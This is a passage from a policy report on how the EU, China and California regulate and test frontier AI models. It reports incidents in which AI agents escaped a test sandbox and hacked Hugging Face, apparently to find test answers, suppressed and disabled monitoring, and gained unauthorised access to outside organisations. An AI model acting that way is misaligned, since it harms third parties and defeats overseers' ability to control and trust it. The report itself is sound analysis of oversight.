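2. It identifies the risks its model could pose. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, such as using a model to deceive people on a large scale. The provider must also look for others.
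3. It evaluates the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be.
4. It compares the results with its own tiers, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed.
5. It decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it has to add protections and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold it.
6. It sends the AI Office a report that explains the decision and the evidence for it.

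For example, a provider's highest cyber tier might cover models that can break into a well-defended company network without help. If its model does this in a simulation, the provider must show that its safeguards would keep that ability from criminals before it releases the model.

The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, though the AI Office can allow up to 15 more working days if the provider supplies an interim version first. The AI Office may therefore have very little time to read the report before customers get the model.

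After release, the provider must monitor how people use the model, update its report and tell the AI Office about serious incidents. The first notice is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, but a company that abandons its framework can now have trouble proving that it complies with Article 55. Any fine from the Commission would be for breaking the Act, not the Code.

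### When outsiders must test a model

The Code generally requires providers to use independent external evaluators as well as run their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rules for these evaluators, who must have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality procedures. The provider must give them adequate access, which can include the model's chain of thought, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. This is much more than the black-box access most outside testers have had.

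A provider can skip external evaluation in two cases. One is when its model is "similarly safe" to a model already shown to comply with the Code, which is judged partly by comparable benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The other is when the provider has made reasonable efforts to find qualified evaluators and failed.

The first exception makes sense for a minor update, which probably doesn't need new outside testing. The second is more worrying because few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, and they are likely to be busiest when several companies release models at once. A provider could then comply with the Code even though no outsider had tested its most dangerous model.

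An early draft of the Code gave the government a bigger role in testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes the draft's promise of enough independent expert testing before deployment, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators". Under the final Code, the provider chooses the evaluators, and the AI Office does not routinely test models before release.

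### Who signed and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, as Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

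Meta refused to sign the Code but must still comply with the Act. Article 55 requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that it may face more requests for information and access. A non-signatory therefore has some freedom to choose its methods but must do more to convince the regulator that they work.

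### What the Commission can do

The Commission acts through the AI Office. Its powers over general-purpose models are in four articles:

| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with its own staff or outside experts | Information from the provider is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
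| 93 | Request compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine a provider | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

Under Article 93, the Commission "requests" action from a provider, but it can fine a provider that ignores the request. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal and recall, oddly, doesn't mention an evaluation. In practice, the Commission would need good evidence to defend a withdrawal in court. If a provider offers to fix the problem itself, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter.

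Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the highest possible fine is:

maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 3% of annual worldwide turnover

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Companies can be fined for refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for information or giving misleading answers.

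Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details. It lets the Commission ask for the model's weights, the computers that host it and every level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would record its tests. Otherwise, the provider could see the test questions and train later models on them. On paper, this is more access than American or British government testers are known to have had.

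The same regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if the model threatens serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This emergency power is the closest EU equivalent to the American letter of June 2026, but the US government did not have to show that Anthropic had broken any rule.

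The emergency power may be open to legal challenge, though no court has ruled on it. The Commission based the regulation on two provisions of the Act, one on arrangements for evaluations and one on the procedure for fines. A company forced to delay a launch could argue that neither allows the Commission to give itself a new way to block models. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that interim measures only let it do so faster.

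Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

### What the digital omnibus changed

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI. One reason given in its preamble is that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the omnibus delayed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products until August 2028.

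The omnibus left the rules for powerful general-purpose models almost unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text marks every passage it changed, with none in the articles on classification, notification, information requests, evaluation or corrective measures. The Commission's powers over models took effect on the original date.

### The first four months of enforcement

On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal questions, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. He had found the AI Office "very cooperative" until these requests.

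The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

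Besides the Hugging Face attack in July, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By then, companies had been legally required to report serious incidents for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet punish them for failing to do so.

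*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development.

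The exemption looks weak for a model already on sale. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack, and it had gone on general release on 9 July, about two weeks before OpenAI confirmed the attack. The exemption is a much better defence for an unreleased model. If it holds, the Act has a serious gap, because the models a company tests before release are its newest and least understood.

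### Access to the 2026 models

The best-documented case of an EU body gaining access to a frontier model in 2026 involved ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, rather than the AI Office. ENISA gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos by June. That month, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

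American export controls explain at most 18 days of the delay. The Commission has not announced that the AI Office has used Article 92 to obtain Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra or any other model. The office may have had informal access, which companies can grant without an announcement, but the public has seen no European test results comparable to the British institute's.

The Act's scope could limit the AI Office's access even if the office uses its powers, because the Act covers models that a provider places on the EU market. Anthropic said that only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so the Commission might have no right to examine it. A model that is good at hacking can still threaten European networks from anywhere.

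The other problem is a conflict with American law, which a British statute would also face. If the US government again barred foreigners from using a model, a developer would break US law by giving European officials access and could be fined in Europe for refusing.

### The burden on developers

Kaplan's complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis, since Article 55 mentions neither risk tiers nor outside evaluators. But the Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation and the reduction of systemic risks, and a provider probably could not show either without deciding what level of risk is too high. The Code is also optional. Most of the large American developers signed it, and they had already written their own safety frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both the Code and California's law, which suggests that a developer can use one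 document for more than one government.

The burden will fall on more developers as more models pass 10²⁵ FLOP, including some models far from the frontier. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would spare the developers of those lesser models, but it would also exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026, and the Commission would have to designate such models one at a time. It seems better to make the presumption easier to rebut for plainly unremarkable models.

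### Reliance on the providers' own tests

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office is "enforcing against definitions it has little power over". Each provider decides what counts as safe, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and none has to disclose that these are decisions. Under the Code, the provider also sets the risk tiers against which it judges its own model. Two companies could get the same score on the same test and reach different conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable.

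One argument for letting providers set the tiers for now is that tests of dangerous capabilities change every few months, so a limit written into law could be out of date before it took effect. The AI Office also sees reports from several companies, so it can ask why one company's limit is much looser than another's. The public can't easily make that comparison, because the Act protects trade secrets in the documents providers submit.

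Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which providers would have to disclose but could still make freely. This would take little effort and make the reports easier to compare, but it would not show whether a provider had run its tests properly. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies. The Commission can already get much of the same access through Article 92, so using that power on at least one leading model is more urgent.

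### The size of the AI Office

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a similar figure for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The AI Office also has to enforce transparency rules and bans on certain uses of AI, including for systems that a company builds on its own model.

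The AI Office can get outside help. The European Commission's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, advises on evaluation methods and can alert the office to systemic risks. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the office on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including tests for the Code's four compulsory risks.

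For a formal evaluation, the Commission can appoint panel members directly, choose experts from a standing list or hire contractors. It must consider whether an expert has had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protection is sensible, but it could rule out some of the best-qualified people, because the leading testing organisations often work for the developers.

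Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the non-profit that scored companies' safety frameworks, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is probably the best way to handle the office's staff shortage. About 40 people can closely read the reports of five or six companies and question the companies about weak points. They would struggle to also build their own tests for all four risks, given how long the much larger British institute spent on a single cyber range.

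The Commission may also hesitate for political reasons, since most of the providers it would need to investigate first are American. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to shape enforcement for years. By early December, the Commission had used only the mildest of its four powers.

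## China's security assessments before public release

China requires companies to test many AI services and file the results with the government before offering the services to the public. By the end of October 2026, more than 1,200 services had completed this procedure. The EU also requires developers of the most capable models to test them, but lets them launch without official approval. The Chinese tests mostly check whether a model's answers are politically acceptable, free of discrimination and respectful of other people's rights. Unlike the American, British and European tests, they don't measure whether the model can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen.

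### Who has to file

China's security assessment requirement comes from the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect in August 2023. Seven government bodies issued the Measures, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion" attributes or a capacity for "social mobilization", meaning they could shape what people think or help them organise. A general chatbot open to the public almost certainly qualifies.

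Article 17 requires the provider of such a service to carry out a security assessment, which an article on the legal site Mondaq calls "a pivotal step" in bringing a product to market. Article 17 also requires the provider to file its algorithm under separate rules that China first wrote for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose which videos to show.

Providers apply through their local cyberspace office. The CAC completes the filing for a service that runs its own model, while the local office registers applications that call a model already on file. In its notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC (国家网信办) counted 1,245 filings and 955 registrations by 31 October. It also told providers to display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently, which makes it easier to spot a service that skipped the process. The notice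 does not give processing times or the number of rejected applications, so it is hard to judge how much the procedure delays a launch.

Four months earlier the totals were 988 filings and 598 registrations, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Registrations have since grown by 60% and filings by 26%, so most of the new entries came from companies building on someone else's model. Few of these services can be near the frontier. The Measures apply to services offered to the public and have no compute threshold, so they cover a modest public chatbot but not a much stronger model that its developer uses only internally.

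### How the test works

The test first appeared in February 2024 in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (TC260-003), published by National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the document set a clear standard for the Article 17 assessment. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard based on that document, took effect on 1 November 2025 and has the same main figures.

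Both list 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information"
- nine kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, gender or age
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy
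- two failings that matter in sensitive services such as medicine and finance: grossly inaccurate answers and answers that are no help to the user

The provider tests its model's answers in three steps:

1. It writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. The bank needs at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 on each of the other 14.
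2. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and puts them to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. People check one sample, and software checks another using keywords or classifiers.
3. It writes two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second.

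The minimum quotas for the main bank add up to

17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions,

so a provider with the smallest permitted bank can choose the subjects of the other 870.

The provider must also check its training data. It can't use a source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In the finished collection, at least 96% of items must be acceptable when people check a sample of at least 4,000, and at least 98% when software checks a sample of at least a tenth of the collection.

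### A pass and a fail

Suppose two providers use the smallest permitted samples and get these results:

| Test | Pass mark | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, out of 1,000 | at least 900 | 930 | 970 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse, out of 300 | at least 285 | 288 | 297 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer, out of 300 | at most 15 | 12 | 24 |
| Result | | pass | fail |

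Model B gives fewer bad answers than Model A but fails because it refuses 8% of the questions it should answer. Those questions must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by teaching its model to avoid politics. The 90% test also applies to the model's output before any outer filtering, so the developer has to train the model itself to give acceptable answers. This may help explain why CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated far more of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese than in English.

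The 90% mark applies to the whole sample, with no separate pass mark for each risk. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25, plus 75 other questions, and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but it would be a poor test for help with weapons, because a single useful answer could do great harm.

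Under the 2024 document, a provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. An in-house report must be signed by the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side, though the legal representative may also fill one of the other two roles. A provider that misses a requirement reports that it meets the rules "partially" and explains why and how it plans to fix this. Neither document obliges the CAC to reject such an application. Officials can also use both documents as a reference, so they can repeat the test and reach their own view.

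Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, because competition in China is fierce and developers release new models quickly. Providers also write their own test questions, so they could make the test easier.

### Dangerous capabilities in the standards

The 2024 document directed providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware, or help create biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for any of these. The 2025 standard has no equivalent clause.

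The tests could still include dangerous requests, since the 31 risks include promoting terrorism and any other content that the law prohibits. A provider might well ask its model how to build a bomb. But this is a limited safeguard evaluation, because it only tests whether the model refuses. Neither document requires anyone to test what information the model can provide with its refusals switched off, or to give it a simulated network to attack.

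### Internal use, research and published weights

The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can develop a model, use it internally or supply it for industrial use without an assessment. This exemption makes sense for rules about content, because the public doesn't see the model's answers, but it leaves a serious gap for loss of control. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, before rules like China's would have required any filing.

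It is less clear whether developers must file before publishing a model's weights. The 2025 standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface. A developer that only posts its weights for download does not clearly meet that definition, so it can probably publish them without filing. Anyone who then uses the weights to run a chatbot for the Chinese public would have to file. The Chinese models that most worry American and British testers, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, therefore reach foreign users through downloadable weights, which the required tests barely cover.

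### Guidance and laboratory tests for frontier risks

China has dealt with cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks mainly through guidance. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) analyses the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the CAC published in September 2025. The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to get knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposes keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. It also proposes "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations to guard against loss of control. It acknowledges that criminals could use open-weight models to train malicious ones, but the only remedy it offers is better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another.

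Framework 2.0 is not binding, but it calls for a system of AI safety assessment, and Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. Four months after the first version of the framework, the standards committee had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

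National Technical Committee 260 issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface says that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. It also says that models show signs of improving themselves, and that people may fail to foresee or control how fast this happens. An appendix covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

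Chinese officials accept that their testing is incomplete. Wang Zhiwei, of a CAC technical centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China urgently needed regular expert testing to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Another official described combining company self-assessment with outside verification and spot checks by regulators, which would be a real improvement on a test that companies write and grade themselves.

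State-backed laboratories already run tests closer to those of the British institute. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has evaluated models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between models. It used a framework written with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, which sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for outcomes the two organizations consider unacceptable. A major state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The Measures don't require developers to submit to tests like these or to act on the results.

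China also has a counterpart to the foreign institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Network. But in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation, WAIO, to replace it as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

### The plans for an AI law

The 2023 Measures and the algorithm filing rules are binding, but the governance frameworks are not. The standard that sets out the test is also formally voluntary, since the "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. Still, a company that wants the CAC to accept its filing has good reason to follow it.

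A broader law may follow. IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on an Artificial Intelligence Law. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the commission, promised faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation and on safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still has no national law devoted to AI, and gives no date for one.

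Standards for the whole life cycle could cover models still in development, which the Measures leave out. Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the news site ifeng. To reduce the burden, the government would offer transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under supervision. None of this yet creates a duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

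China's leaders have talked about these dangers more openly in 2026. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American research institute MIRI, quotes President Xi Jinping's call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, so it is not a balanced sample of official opinion. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called in September for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to control AI risks.

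Other evidence suggests less urgency. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. The think tank that tested coding models ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in the near term.

### Testing at scale or censorship

Sheehan and Singer consider control of politically sensitive content the main motive for China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. They also judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. The question bank fits their view of what motivates the rules, since at least 850 of the 1,130 questions that the standard assigns to particular risks concern "socialist core values" or discrimination. The discrimination questions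 would be unremarkable in many countries, but the rules on subversion and the national image make the test a tool of censorship.

The system still shows that a government can make testing a condition of public release for a whole industry. Chinese companies kept launching competitive models under it, which is evidence against the claim that any such requirement would stop development. But it is weaker evidence about more demanding tests, because the Chinese test takes much less time and effort. A provider can put 1,600 questions to a model in an afternoon, whereas a cyber range like UK AISI's takes months to build and many hours to run. No government could run tests of that kind on 133 new services every two months, and only a handful of models would need them.

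China could add such tests for its strongest models without building a new system, since the duty to file and the offices that handle filings already exist. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) similarly recommends that Chinese regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risks and make frontier developers maintain safety frameworks like those the EU's Code of Practice calls for. It argues that these measures would fit the prevention and monitoring stages of the emergency-response system China already uses for other disasters.

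## Laws that make developers report their own tests: California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets developers choose their own tests but requires the largest ones to publish their methods and follow them, and no California agency tests models. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect three weeks after SB 53, also leaves the testing to the developer. China, by contrast, tells companies which test to run and what score counts as a pass.

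### The bill that failed

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to:

- write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down before training it;
- test whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties, and record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them;
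- withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year to check that they were complying;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill would also have exposed developers to lawsuits over harm their models caused. Technology companies campaigned against it, and eight of California's members of Congress intervened (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

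That objection applies equally to the law he signed a year later, which uses the same compute threshold. The main difference between the two bills is in the duties they impose. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the governor, recommended "trust but verify", and Wiener's second bill, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, relied mainly on disclosure. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that industry lobbying had weakened this bill too.

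### Which developers SB 53 covers

GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the text of the Act, which defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers.

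Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 suggests that the threshold is badly placed. If most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a safety report for each of them, even though some advanced the frontier. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions, and the disclosure seems a strong reason to change them.

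The Act addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to Skadden's summary, the incident must involve the model helping with nuclear, biological or similar weapons, carrying out attacks or crimes without supervision, or escaping control.

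### What developers must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what protections it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from models that the developer uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

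The Act doesn't set a minimum standard for any of this. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, developers only have to describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. So a company could set a very high threshold for danger and still comply.

The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Zhu's study of seven companies found that they had often failed to explain such changes when their frameworks were voluntary.

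Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

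Developers may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published. They must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

### What developers must tell the state

Reports to the state go to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters. Large developers send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

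All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which the Act defines as any of the following:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

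The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year, starting in 2027.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the Act requires, makes a misleading statement about its risks, or breaks its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is at most 0.2% of revenue, compared with a maximum of 3% under the EU's AI Act. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue has duties under the Act but doesn't face this penalty for ignoring them.

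SB 53 does not let state officials demand a model for testing or delay its release, so the state depends heavily on company insiders to learn whether a report is accurate. The Act bars developers from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical incidents for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates on what the company has done about them.

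### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "High" for cyber ability, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that these safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

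The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged breach was embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The attorney general's office replied only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

The dispute exposed a weakness in SB 53, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. They risk a penalty for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one. The state could counter this by requiring more detail. *Trust but Verify*, a study the Carnegie Endowment published in November, treats how detailed frameworks must be as one of the main decisions California still has to make.

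### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious incident of the year fell outside the reporting rules. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards off. The models found a flaw in the only service that connected their test environment to the outside world, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

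State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho. KQED is nearly right in saying that the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, but the law's fourth type of incident doesn't require any injury.

It is debatable whether the attack fitted that fourth type. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to make a model deceive its developer. But an official would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The state's reading was therefore reasonable, though not the only one possible.

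A later case comes closer to the definition. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

The deadline is also a problem. The 15 days start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly can keep missing incidents without violating the deadline. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* filed by the California Attorney General's Office.

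SB 1047 might well have required a report. Its definition of an incident included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Soon after the attack, Wiener defended SB 53 as "meaningful and impactful", but by September he was arguing that the original bill had been the better choice.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The change would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if it did not cause 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.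 It would be a clear improvement, though it would miss an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring and harms nobody else.

### Enforcement through other laws

California Attorney General Rob Bonta had begun building an AI accountability programme by February 2026, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

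Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of his complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

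Some of these allegations resemble breaches of SB 53, which also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Bonta probably chose other laws because SB 53 offers only a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and he wants a court to change how OpenAI works and take any profits from the risky practices. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

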